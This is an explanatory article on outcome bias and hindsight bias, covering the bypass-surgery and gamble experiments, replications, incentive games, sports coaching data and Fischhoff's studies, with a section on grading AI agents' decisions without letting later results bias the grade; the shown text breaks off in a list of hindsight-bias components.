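# Outcome bias: judging decisions whose results were partly luck

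## Good decisions, bad results and the two biases

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result gives no new information about how well the decision maker chose. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think, after an event, that it was more likely or easier to foresee than it seemed beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, and experiments in 1988 gave outcome bias its standard form. Both biases matter whenever people judge a choice after learning its consequences, as in malpractice suits, accident inquiries, staff appraisals and, more recently, reviews of work done by AI systems.

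The usual illustration is a heart operation described in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). A man of 55 has chest pain so bad that he has given up a job he enjoyed. A bypass would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the surgery. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Baron and Hershey asked people to rate the physician's decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and reminded them to rate the quality of the thinking. People gave lower ratings when the man died, although the physician had made the same choice for the same reasons.

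### Decision quality, result and luck

If 70 is the life expectancy of those who survive the surgery, then before the operation the man is choosing between ten more years with pain and a 92% chance of fifteen years without it. Counting only years, the operation gives an expected 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years against 10, and it would remain the better choice until the risk of death reached one in three. A man who fears dying next week far more than he values his late sixties could still refuse. Baron and Hershey chose an 8% risk after pilot work because it made the decision look difficult. Two sensible reviewers may therefore disagree about whether the physician was right, but neither has grounds to judge the decision differently depending on whether the man lived or died, since the calculation is the same in both cases.

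That calculation is part of the *foresight view*, which is how the decision looked with only the information available beforehand. *Decision quality* is how good the choice was, given what the decision maker knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. The *result*, or outcome, is what happened afterwards, whether because of the decision or by chance. *Luck* is the part of the result that the decision maker could neither control nor foresee with the information available. The physician decided to accept an 8% risk of death, but whether this particular patient would be among the 8% was luck.

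The clause about what the decision maker "could reasonably have found out" means that avoidable ignorance counts against them. A physician who never looked up the death rate deserves a poor grade even if the patient thrives. Similarly, Roese and Vohs (2012) point out in *Hindsight Bias* that the law of many nations allows a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted, and treats later discoveries, such as forensic test results, as irrelevant to the quality of the decision.

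People say it was "a good decision to have the fish" when the fish turns out to be delicious, and no one calls this a fallacy. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, trace the ambiguity to the word "decision", which can mean the process of choosing or the whole episode, including its outcome. The remark about the fish refers to the whole episode, while decision quality concerns the process of choosing. A reviewer who asks colleagues whether something "was a good decision" may therefore get answers about either one.

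### Who knew what

Baron and Hershey sort information about the possible outcomes and their probabilities by who has it. *Actor information* is what only the decision maker knew when deciding. In a real bypass case, it might include how frail the patient looked on the morning of the consultation, if nobody wrote that down. *Judge information* is what only the reviewer knows when reviewing the decision, most importantly the result. *Joint information* is what both have, which here is the 8% and the two life expectancies. The decision maker and the reviewer can be the same person at different times, as when a physician keeps thinking about an old case.

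When there is no actor information left, because the reviewer has everything the decision maker had, the result becomes irrelevant to the grade. The argument is short. Write *I* for all the relevant information that the decision maker had or could reasonably have obtained, *a* for the chosen option, and *Q(a, I)* for the quality of choosing *a* on the strength of *I*. A reviewer who has only part of *I* must estimate *Q*, and the result *R* may help with the estimate by hinting at the missing part. A reviewer who has all of *I*, and who knows what it implies, has nothing left to estimate:

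E[*Q(a, I)* | *I*, *R*] = *Q(a, I)*, whatever *R* turns out to be.

A bet on a deck of cards illustrates the same point. Somebody bets on red at even odds, knowing that the deck holds 26 red cards and 26 black ones, and a black card comes up. The bettor has lost money but learned nothing new about the deck, and so nothing new about whether the bet was wise.

The philosopher Brian Hedden shows in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* why it matters that the reviewer "knows what it implies". A reviewer might have raw statistics on a chemical and a rare cancer but only half remember the formula for analysing them. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If the reviewer then learns that an exposed person did get cancer, it is rational to lean towards 0.999. The reviewer had all the evidence but still learned something from the result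 about what that evidence had supported. Equal access to the facts is therefore not quite enough to make a result irrelevant. The reviewer also needs a firm probability, such as the 8% in the bypass story.

Baron and Hershey also revised their materials to rule out other reasons for judging the physician by the outcome. Readers might take a patient's death as a sign of poor surgical skill, and in a pilot version people cited skill as a reason for letting the outcome count in predictions of the physician's competence. A later version of the story therefore specified that the physician who makes the decision never carries out the procedure and has no control over which member of the hospital staff does. A reviewer could also object that the physician should have looked for more information, but under the same instructions the physician had no more relevant information than the reader, and nobody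 could have discovered any more.

A reviewer still doesn't know how much the man minded his pain compared with the prospect of an early death. The decision depends partly on this, but the reviewer can't learn it from the man's death on the operating table.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), who reused the bypass story word for word in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, describe an unbiased judge as one who uses only the information the decision maker had at the time. In real reviews, the judge rarely has all of that information. Hedden observes that a long-serving railway employee or a therapist has first-hand impressions that no briefing file can convey, and in such cases the result can be fair evidence about what the reviewer cannot see.

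### Two routes from a result to a grade

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can leave the same mark on a grade sheet, but they get there differently. Baron and Hershey drew the difference as a diagram, which comes down to this:

- Hindsight bias: result → judged probability of that result → grade
- Outcome bias: result → grade

A reviewer who learns that the bypass patient died may rate the physician lower because of either bias. Hindsight bias makes the reviewer feel that the risk of death was much higher than 8%, and the reviewer faults the physician for taking it. A reviewer with outcome bias still believes the risk was 8% but rates the physician lower because the patient died.

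Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, explain how misjudging probability can affect legal blame. Two drivers, Frank and Su, are both alert and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su reaches the office without incident. People who look back on Frank's drive tend to overestimate how foreseeable the accident was. They then think that he took a substantial risk, that he was negligent not to notice it, and that he deserves more blame than Su. Kneer and Skoczeń stress that these later steps are reasonable, since someone who overlooks a bigger risk really is more negligent. The only error is in the estimated probability, so people can reason carefully from it and still treat Frank unjustly.

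Roese and Vohs use a malpractice suit to illustrate hindsight bias without outcome bias. A physician finds nothing on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows an unmistakable tumour, and a second physician, who has seen the later image, testifies that the first should have spotted the growth. Suppose this witness would criticise any failure to spot a visible tumour equally harshly, whatever happened to the patient. Then the witness's only mistake is about how visible the tumour was on the first X-ray. Roese and Vohs add that the later X-ray is a proper guide to the patient's future treatment, but that using it to judge a physician who could not have had it leads to error.

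Outcome bias is easiest to isolate when the odds are known. In another of Baron and Hershey's stories, a man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. He takes the gamble, which is worth $240 on average, and wins nothing. A reviewer could reasonably call him rash for giving up a sure $200. But the loss is no evidence that the odds were worse than they looked, so calling him rash only because he lost is outcome bias.

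Both biases can affect a judgment when a case has a terrible ending and no stated probability. Kneer and Skoczeń describe a strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, who houses her pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions in earlier years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on new kitchens for them. An unforeseen downpour then floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. A reviewer can overestimate how likely the flood was, then judge the decision even more harshly because three people died. The decision may still have been poor, and Kneer and Skoczeń think a reasonable person would have seen a substantial risk. But if it was poor, it would have been equally poor had the river stayed low.

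Blank and colleagues point out that hindsight bias requires only knowledge of the result, while outcome bias depends on whether the result was good or bad. Roese and Vohs give an example of hindsight bias in which a voter put Barack Obama's chances at about 60% in August 2008 but, after the election, recalls having put them at at least 80%. The voter need not have been pleased or sorry about the result. Outcome bias might come, for instance, from a wish to restore a sense of justice by punishing a surgeon whose patient died. Blank and colleagues also doubt that hindsight bias is always a step between the result and the grade given to the decision, as it is in Baron and Hershey's diagram. They think the two biases can also affect a grade side by side, and that which account fits must be decided case by case.

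On either account, fixing the probability in advance prevents hindsight bias only if the reviewer believes the figure, and it does not prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey concede that people may privately doubt what they are told about the decision maker's information. If a reviewer privately replaces 8% with a higher figure, the outcome can again affect the judgment by changing the estimated probability.

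### Doctors, overseers and AI agents

A *reviewer* is the person or model that grades a decision afterwards. So far the decision makers have been doctors, drivers and a farmer, but the same problem arises with overseers and AI agents. An *overseer* is the person or model that approves, rejects or scores another's actions before their results arrive. An *agent* is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, says such systems act on their environment with some autonomy and use tools as needed. An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its actions and what it observed after each one.

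The trajectory and the result can differ. The AI company Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that announces in its last message that it has booked the flight. That message is part of the trajectory, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Overseers take the foresight view because they judge an action before its results are known. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method for AI agents based on this view. The overseer, defined broadly as "whatever the source of the reward is", scores how useful an action is likely to be for what comes later, and the score must not depend on observing what the action led to. Such an approval is a decision under uncertainty. Somebody who lets an agent alter a database, knowing of a small risk of losing records, is in much the same position as the physician with the 8% risk. If the records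 are lost, whoever reviews the approval will know the outcome, as Baron and Hershey's readers did.

With agents, a reviewer can come unusually close to having only joint information. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) store every message and action the agent produced, along with the complete output of each tool. Their agents write tests for software bugs, and a second model grades the work from the stored record. The grader is shown the verdict on the finished test in only some runs. No hospital file preserves what a physician saw and thought in such detail. But the record covers only what the agent looked at, so a reviewer who wants to know what the agent could reasonably have found out must also consider the files it never opened.

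A long trajectory also contains many small results before the final one. If an agent deletes a file at step three and an error message appears at step four, a grader who reads the whole record knows how step three turned out, even with the final verdict hidden. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of model-written critiques of agents' work, deals with this by grading one step at a time. For each step, the grading model receives the information the agent had, including the list of available tools, and what the agent then did. It receives nothing from later steps, so it grades the deletion without seeing the error message.

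## How far a known result shifts the grade

Hiding later events from a grader, as the *Counsel* dataset does, is worthwhile only if seeing them would change the grade by much. Baron and Hershey measured this change in five experiments with students. In the first four, the students rated pairs of stories that differed only in the ending. The size of the shift is the average rating after the good ending minus the average after the bad one.

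### Five experiments with students

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania each rated 15 medical decisions on the scale from −3 to 3. Four of these were versions of the bypass story, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and the patient either lived or died. Across all the stories, a good ending raised the rating by 0.70 points. The physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the patient lived, close to the rating for "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". It averaged −0.05 when the patient died, which means that operating and not operating were judged about equally good.

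Every student saw both endings of each story, with the two versions far apart in the questionnaire. The two ratings were identical in 46% of pairs, higher for the success in 44%, and higher for the failure in 9%. Many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey note that this design makes small effects easier to detect but also shrinks them, because students could repeat an earlier answer, unlike a reviewer who sees only one ending.

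For two of the pairs it is possible to calculate the right grade. A patient has disease A or disease B, with equal probability, and the physician must pick a test to tell them apart. Treatment always cures A but cures B only one time in three. The first test correctly identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of those with B, while the second identifies 86% and 98%. If treating the wrong disease cures nobody, the chances of a cure are:

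Test 1: 0.5 × 0.92 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 1/3 ≈ 0.593

Test 2: 0.5 × 0.86 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98 × 1/3 ≈ 0.593

The tests are equally good, so choosing the first one deserves a 0. Students' grades averaged close to that when the treatment worked (−0.07 and −0.22) and were lower when it failed (−1.30 and −1.35). In these stories, the bad result seems to have lowered the grades, although nobody knows what grades the students would have given without knowing the result. They may have disliked the first test from the start, in which case learning that the treatment worked raised their grades.

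Later experiments used a wider scale, from −30 to 30, to encourage finer judgments. The shifts in the first four experiments are shown below. The figure for the second was calculated from the averages for its six pairs of stories.

| Experiment | Students | What they rated | Average shift | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | 0.70 of 6 points | 12% |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | 5.4 of 60 points | 9% |
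| 3 | 40 | Gambles, when the chosen option won or lost | 9.9 of 60 points | 17% |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles, when the rejected option would have won or lost | 5.0 of 60 points | 8% |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions | 2.9 of 60 points | 5% |
| 4 | 25 | The physician's future competence | 3.4 of 100 points | 3% |

In one story from the second experiment, outcome bias was a smaller problem than misunderstanding the decision. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even after a positive X-ray, the probability would be only 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. The X-ray cannot change the treatment, so the physician should skip it. Students rated skipping it at −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer.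 They rated ordering it at 16.8 and 11.2. The cancer lowered the ratings by 6 to 8 points, but skipping the X-ray lowered them by 18 to 20, so hiding the result from these students would not have corrected their larger error.

The third experiment replaced the hospital cases with a bet on a fair roulette wheel. Students rated a man who chose between a sure $200 and a gamble on $300. His average rating was 7.5 if he gambled and won, and −6.5 if he gambled and lost. When he took the sure $200, the students were also told how the gamble would have turned out. They gave him 15.1 if it would have lost but only 9.3 if it would have won, marking him down for missing a prize he could not have foreseen. Surgery cases can't be used to test this, because nobody finds out how the same patient would have fared without the operation. But investors often do find out what they missed, because they can keep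 watching the price of a share they decided not to buy.

In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey also asked students to predict the physician's future competence, imagining that prospective patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. A score of 50 meant better than half the physicians in the United States. Baron and Hershey kept only the ratings of students who said afterwards that the outcome should not count. The outcome still affected both the grades and the predictions, and students whose grades shifted more also tended to shift their predictions more (a correlation of 0.85). A chance result in one case can therefore affect how well a reviewer expects the same person to do in the next. However, the typical student was more consistent than the averages suggest, and gave the same competence score for both outcomes in 62% of the pairs.

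In the last experiment, 111 students in Baron's class on decision making each saw only one outcome. They imagined that another student would twice choose a deck of cards for both of them, with each of them winning $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck had 26 red cards and 26 black, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. Each person first said whether they would let the other student make two more such choices, at prices ranging from receiving $5 to paying $5. Then they learned that the other student had tried one deck and switched to the other, and had either won both times or lost both times. They then answered the same question again.

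When the mystery deck came first, both students switched to the ordinary deck, but only the loser was right to. Drawing a winning red card is evidence that the mystery deck holds many red cards, and drawing a losing black card is evidence that it holds few. Someone who initially thought all proportions equally likely would put the chance that the next card from the mystery deck is red at two in three after a win and one in three after a loss. The chance with the ordinary deck is one in two, so the winner should have stayed with the mystery deck.

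The class still trusted the winner more. Of the 29 people who saw the mystery deck win, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who saw it lose, three became more willing and 12 less. When the ordinary deck came first, the results went in the same direction, but fewer people changed their answers. Across the whole class, 60% did not change theirs. Hardly anyone seemed aware of being influenced. Of those whose willingness followed the result, only one gave it as a reason, writing that the other student "still beat the odds".

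### The replication of 2023

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. So Aiyer and colleagues repeated the four bypass stories online with 692 people, after registering their main predictions and analyses. Each person read one version and had to answer questions about it correctly, including whether the operation had succeeded, before grading the decision.

| Who chose the operation | Average grade after success | Average grade after failure | Difference | Effect size d |
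|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The *effect size d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups, so it can be used to compare studies with different scales. If grades follow a bell curve, a d of 1.10 means that a randomly chosen reader of the successful version will grade the physician higher than a randomly chosen reader of the failed version about 78% of the time. A d of 0.77 gives 71%, and no effect would give 50%. Aiyer and colleagues print margins of error that are somewhat too narrow for groups of about 170 people. The margins should be roughly 0.87 to 1.33 for physicians and 0.55 to 0.99 for patients, which still leave no doubt that the effect exists.

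Grades also varied more when the operation failed. Their standard deviation was about 0.8 after a success, but after a failure it was 1.55 for physicians and 1.36 for patients. Some readers evidently still approved of the decision after a failure, while others condemned it. Two reviewers who would have agreed about a success may well disagree about the same decision once it has failed, and their disagreement may look like a difference of professional opinion.

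Some of the harshness towards the physician was unrelated to luck. When asked to explain their grades, 45 people who read that the physician had decided raised ethical concerns, mostly that the choice belonged to the patient, compared with only three who read that the patient had decided. The objection is equally valid whether the man lives or dies, yet 29 of the 45 had read about a failure. A bad result may have prompted people to look for a fault and find a real one. The 0.77 for patients is therefore the better estimate of how much luck alone shifts a grade.

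Both figures are well above those from 1988, which Aiyer and colleagues calculate as 0.53 for the physician's bypass decision and 0.21 for the patient's. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in design. Students in the original study could repeat their earlier ratings, and the 1988 figures come from a formula for paired ratings, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. The replication's comprehension questions may also have exaggerated the effect by making people state the result just before grading. In a review prompted by an accident, though, the result is likely to be at least as prominent.

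A more awkward difference is that most of the online participants thought they should take the outcome into account. In 1988, seven of the eight students questioned after the first experiment said the outcome should not affect their ratings, and the eighth was unsure. In the fourth experiment, 29 of 33 said the same about the quality of a decision. The online participants answered the question on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and every group averaged above 4. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2.

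Students at a selective university may have absorbed a principle that the public does not share. Alternatively, some participants may have taken "decision" to mean the whole episode, in which case they were right to count the result. The replication cannot distinguish these participants from those who were grading the choice but were swayed by the result. Its large effect sizes therefore show how much a result changes an ordinary person's grade, and the bias itself could be smaller. An organisation that wants its reviewers to grade only the choice cannot assume that they already know to do so.

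The 44 dissenters come closest to a test of pure bias, and they also gave higher grades after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), a d of 0.64. But with so few people, the true effect could be near zero or larger than in the full sample. They also answered the question about outcomes after giving their grade, and people who had read about a failure were slightly less inclined to say that outcomes matter. The dissenters who read about a success may therefore differ in other ways from those who read about a failure. The fourth experiment of 1988, in which everyone whose ratings counted had rejected the use of outcomes, remains the stronger evidence that people shift against their own principles.

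Neither study included a group that graded the bypass decision without learning how it ended, so we can't tell whether the man's survival raised the grade or his death lowered it. If failures lower grades, outcome bias mainly hurts careful people who were unlucky, but if successes raise them, the main danger is that reckless decisions go unnoticed because they happened to work.

### Testing the proposed causes

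Baron and Hershey suggest that a result changes which arguments come to mind. When a patient dies on the operating table, the risk of death stands out, and the case against operating seems stronger. In their second experiment, they tested this by asking students to rate considerations, such as the possibility that the operation would kill the patient, from 0 (irrelevant) to 30 (decisive). If they are right, a good result should make the arguments for the decision seem weightier than the arguments against it.

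That happened when a physician had chosen surgery but not when the patient had, nor in the stories about the X-ray, even though grades shifted in all of these cases. The roulette experiment gave a similarly mixed result. Ratings of the arguments changed with the outcome when the man had taken the riskier gamble, but showed no clear change when he had turned it down, although his grades still moved by 5 points. Baron and Hershey conclude that attention to arguments explains at most part of the effect. Even the positive findings could have another explanation, because the students rated the considerations after grading the decision. Someone who has just marked a physician down for a death may call the risk important to justify the mark.

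A second explanation is that outcome bias is a sensible rule applied too widely. People may learn to treat bad results as a sign of bad decisions, perhaps from seeing others punished after bad results, and keep doing so even when they have all the facts. Several students who defended counting the outcome said something similar, and the online participants' high ratings are also consistent with this explanation.

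If people applied the rule deliberately, though, the outcome should not have shifted the grades of those who rejected it, but in the fourth experiment it did. Aiyer and colleagues also tested statistically whether the importance people gave to outcomes accounted for the shift, and found no sign that it did. This test was weak because almost everyone rated outcomes as important, which left little variation to analyze. People could also follow the rule out of habit without endorsing it. The only measure that accounted for some of the shift, about 15%, was whether people thought most others would have gone ahead with the operation. Those who read about a success thought so more often. Aiyer and colleagues treat this finding as preliminary, and here too people may have settled on the grade first and formed the belief about others afterward.

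Participants may also have suspected that they hadn't been told everything, and so treated the result as a clue to what was missing. If this caused the shift, it should be smallest where hidden knowledge is least plausible. Baron and Hershey introduced a roulette wheel partly for this reason, since nobody can know more about a fair wheel than its odds. The shift there was 9.9 points, nearly twice the 5.4 in the medical stories on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and different stakes, but suspicion can hardly be the main cause if the shift is larger where there is nothing more to know. It may help explain why a bad result lowers physicians' grades more than patients', since it is easier to suspect a physician of knowing something more.

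The last suggestion is that people treat luck as a lasting personal trait. One student wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Baron and Hershey connect this with Ellen Langer's experiment, in which people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked its number themselves, as though their choice had improved its chances. The predictions of competence and the trust in lucky card players fit this idea, but they fit the overextended rule just as well. Baron and Hershey say they did not test the belief in luck directly.

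### When grades cost money

The students risked nothing by grading carelessly, and people might try harder to ignore luck when a judgment costs them money. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, built a game to test this. They recruited 266 students at two American universities and paired them anonymously, with new partners in each of 13 rounds. One player in each pair, the principal, has $7 and wins another $6 if a die lands on a winning number. The principal starts with one winning number. The other player, the agent, has $13 and can buy the principal up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each. The principal sees how many the agent bought and may fine the agent up to $4, paying 25 cents for every dollar of the fine.

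The agent controls only how many winning numbers to buy, and the principal knows exactly how many that was. A die roll then decides the result. Principals who saw the roll before setting the fine still charged $0.67 less when they had won than when they had lost. Each extra number the agent bought reduced the fine by $0.36, so a lucky roll reduced it by nearly as much as buying two more numbers.

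Other principals set the fine before they saw the roll, which provides the comparison group that the bypass studies lack. For an agent who bought two numbers, which is about the average, Brownback and Kuhn's estimates imply a fine of $1.27 after a loss, $0.60 after a win and roughly $1 when the principal did not yet know the result. Bad luck seems to have raised the fine about as much as good luck lowered it. The $1 figure comes from different principals and has a wide margin of error, so the two effects may differ more than these estimates suggest.

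Knowing the roll also seemed to make principals less attentive to what the agent had done. Brownback and Kuhn say in their introduction that fines were twice as responsive to the agent's effort when luck was hidden, but their main estimate is smaller. An extra number reduced the fine by $0.57 when the roll was hidden, 58% more than the $0.36 when it was visible. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time (13% under a stricter calculation), so the loss of attention to effort is only probable, though luck's influence on the fines is well established.

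A principal who has just lost $6 may fine the agent out of annoyance, or to bring a richer partner down to the same level. Neither motive applies to outsiders. Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the die and let them spend their own money on fines, with each dollar of fine costing them 10 cents. These third parties fined a lucky agent $0.28 less, or about a quarter less, than an unlucky one who had bought the same number of winning numbers. Each extra number bought lowered the fine by $0.20, so the roll affected the fine as much as 1.4 extra numbers would. The bias therefore persisted among judges who had no loss to be disappointed about. These fines also weaken the idea that outcome bias is only a confusion over the word "decision", since nobody had to interpret the word to set a fine.

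Another 100 people took part in an experiment close to the missing test of whether people mistake luck for a personal trait. They saw how many numbers an agent had bought in one round and how the die had fallen, then guessed the agent's average purchase over all 13 rounds. A guess within 0.10 of the truth earned them a dollar. Despite this incentive to be accurate, they guessed 0.16 numbers higher when the roll had been lucky, which suggests that luck made the agent seem more generous in general.

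Brownback and Kuhn think such beliefs contribute to outcome bias, but a rough calculation suggests that they explain only a small part of it. One extra number raised the guess by 0.46 and lowered the third parties' fines by $0.20. If fines depended only on how generous the agent seemed, a rise of 0.16 in the guess would lower them by 0.16 / 0.46 × $0.20, or about $0.07. They actually fell by $0.28. Something else, perhaps a habit of punishing whenever things go badly, must account for most of the rest.

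Principals showed little wish to protect themselves from the effect. Among those who could choose whether to see the roll before setting the fine, about 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost them 25 cents. Agents understood the situation better. Those who could decide what the principal saw revealed 85% of lucky rolls and 46% of unlucky ones, and revealing a win reduced the fine. A reviewer who relies on people to report their own results should likewise expect to hear about good results more often than bad ones.

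A further danger arises when the reviewer can also see how the rejected option would have turned out. In *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (2025), the economist Moritz Loewenfeld designs an experiment in which agents choose between two lotteries, one of them plainly better, and principals who see both results decide whether to pay a bonus. A lottery can be plainly better and still lose most direct comparisons. Suppose lottery B pays the number rolled on a die in dollars, while lottery A pays $7 on a one and a dollar less than B on any other roll. A's possible prizes are $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $7, and B's are $1 through $6, so anyone who prefers more money should choose A. Yet A pays less than B on five rolls out of six. If principals resent a missed prize as Baron and Hershey's students did, an agent who chooses well will usually disappoint them. Loewenfeld's model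 predicts that such principals can end up rewarding the choice they themselves like least.

### Experts and field evidence

Experience might protect people from outcome bias where money does not, but the evidence from medicine is thin and mixed. Aiyer and colleagues mention one study in which the bias was weaker among more senior people and another in which it grew stronger when professional identity was prominent. They also describe a peer-review experiment in which reviewers received one of two invented manuscripts that were identical apart from the results. Reviewers recommended publication more often when the manuscript reported a positive finding than when it reported none. These were experts doing their normal work, but the result is not clear evidence of outcome bias, because a journal may have good reason to value a positive finding more.

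Professional sport offers better evidence because coaches make the same kinds of decision repeatedly and the records are complete. But a result normally carries information. A team that loses by 20 points has probably played badly, and its coach should respond. To show outcome bias, a researcher has to find a part of the result that carries no information about the coach's choices.

The economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price studied how coaches reacted to very close games. In the 2011 version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, they reported that American football coaches revised their strategy more often after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. The 2015 version found the same pattern in basketball, including after losses that everyone had expected. According to *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article about the basketball study, in more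 than 20,000 games in the NBA, the top American men's league, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

The comparison works because a one-point win and a one-point loss reflect almost the same performance. Narrow winners and narrow losers had nearly identical winning records over the five games before and the five games after. Yet the chance of a new line-up jumped right where a win became a loss.

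Lefgren and his colleagues used free throws as a second way to isolate luck. A player takes these unguarded shots after a foul, and the opposing coach has almost no influence on whether they go in. A team takes about 25 in a game and makes about 75% of them, with large swings from night to night. In February 2010 the Detroit Pistons made only 10 of 22 while their opponents, the Los Angeles Clippers, made 22 of 24. Detroit lost by six, but if both teams had shot free throws at the average rate, the margin would have been about 10 points better for Detroit.

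When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, a swing worth about two and a half points, coaches became about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters for the next game. That response is small, but it is the clearest sign of outcome bias in this research because almost nothing but luck can explain the swing. A coach might conceivably influence opponents' accuracy by having players foul the weaker shooters, but if some coaches had this skill, their opponents' accuracy would have been consistent from game to game, and it was not. Betting markets could not predict it either.

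A coach who knows a loss was bad luck may still change the line-up to satisfy the owner or the fans, so a new line-up doesn't always reflect a lower grade for the old one. Whatever the motive, the changes seem to be mistakes. BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again*, a release from the economists' university, reports their estimate that hasty adjustments led to about one extra loss per team each season. All the coaches in the sample were prone to making them.

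Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, reproduced the NBA result and found similar behaviour in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. They also found that the effect has weakened over time, which suggests that experts' outcome bias is not fixed. Coaches may have learned from the growing use of statistics, or owners may have become more patient.

Club owners and directors are a closer match for a reviewer because they judge someone else's decisions. In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) studied when European football clubs dismiss their managers, and measured luck by injuries to the opposing teams' players. A manager whose opponents are missing players has easier games but can take no credit for that. This luck significantly influenced which managers were dismissed.

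The most recent study, *For What It's Worth* (van Ours, 2025), covers every mid-season change of manager in the top English, French, German, Italian and Spanish leagues from 2017/18 to 2024/25. It concludes that outcome bias makes these decisions economically inefficient. The Erasmus School of Economics' summary, *Irrational managerial changes remain the norm in Europe’s top football leagues*, explains that clubs mistake short runs of results, which depend heavily on chance, for evidence of a manager's competence. It also attributes the improvement that follows a sacking to chance. A club that sacks its manager after an unlucky run will usually see better results soon afterwards, because luck tends to return to normal whoever is in charge. The directors can then misread the improvement as proof that they were right.

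## How a known result inflates what seems foreseeable

Baron and Hershey told readers of the bypass story that the risk of death was 8%. Most real decisions come without a stated probability, so a reviewer has to estimate how likely the result looked beforehand. The reviewer usually already knows what happened, and hindsight bias distorts the estimate.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The standard demonstration comes from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a real but unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and their officers "learned caution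 only after sharp reverses". The students considered four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

Fischhoff divided the students into five groups at random. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence presenting one of the endings as what had really happened, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four read something false. All the students then used the information in the passage to estimate the probability of each ending, with the four estimates adding up to 100%. They also rated how relevant each fact in the passage had been to the outcome. Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two patients in psychotherapy.

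This gave 24 comparisons, and in all of them students gave an ending a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), and the effect was largest for endings that had seemed unlikely.

Nobody had asked these students to ignore the ending. In a second experiment, 80 others read all four stories, each with an ending, and were told to answer as if they didn't know it. The average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how students who did not know the ending had answered. Those who had read an ending themselves guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

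These are the average probabilities for the war story in the first two experiments:

| Ending | Experiment 1, without the ending | Experiment 1, with the ending | Experiment 2, without the ending | Experiment 2, with an instruction to ignore the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 29.4% | 29.8% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
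| Stalemate, settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 12.4% | 21.2% |

In the second experiment, the war story produced hardly any bias, with an average rise of about 1 point, compared with 8 to 14 points for the other three stories. Fischhoff attributed this to chance, which is plausible with only 15 to 20 students in each group. But the weak result also means that a replication using only the war story could find very little even if the bias is real.

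Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, also tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the probability of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they were for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not. This design lets researchers check each person's memory against a written forecast, whereas the war story only lets them compare groups. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *On Being Wise After the Event*, describe the same pattern with plain facts. People who learn that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high remember their earlier guesses as closer to 300 than they were.

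### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

For a long time researchers treated all these results as one phenomenon. Roese and Vohs separate three, each with its own catchphrase:

- Memory distortion: "I said it would happen."
- Inevitability: "It had to happen."
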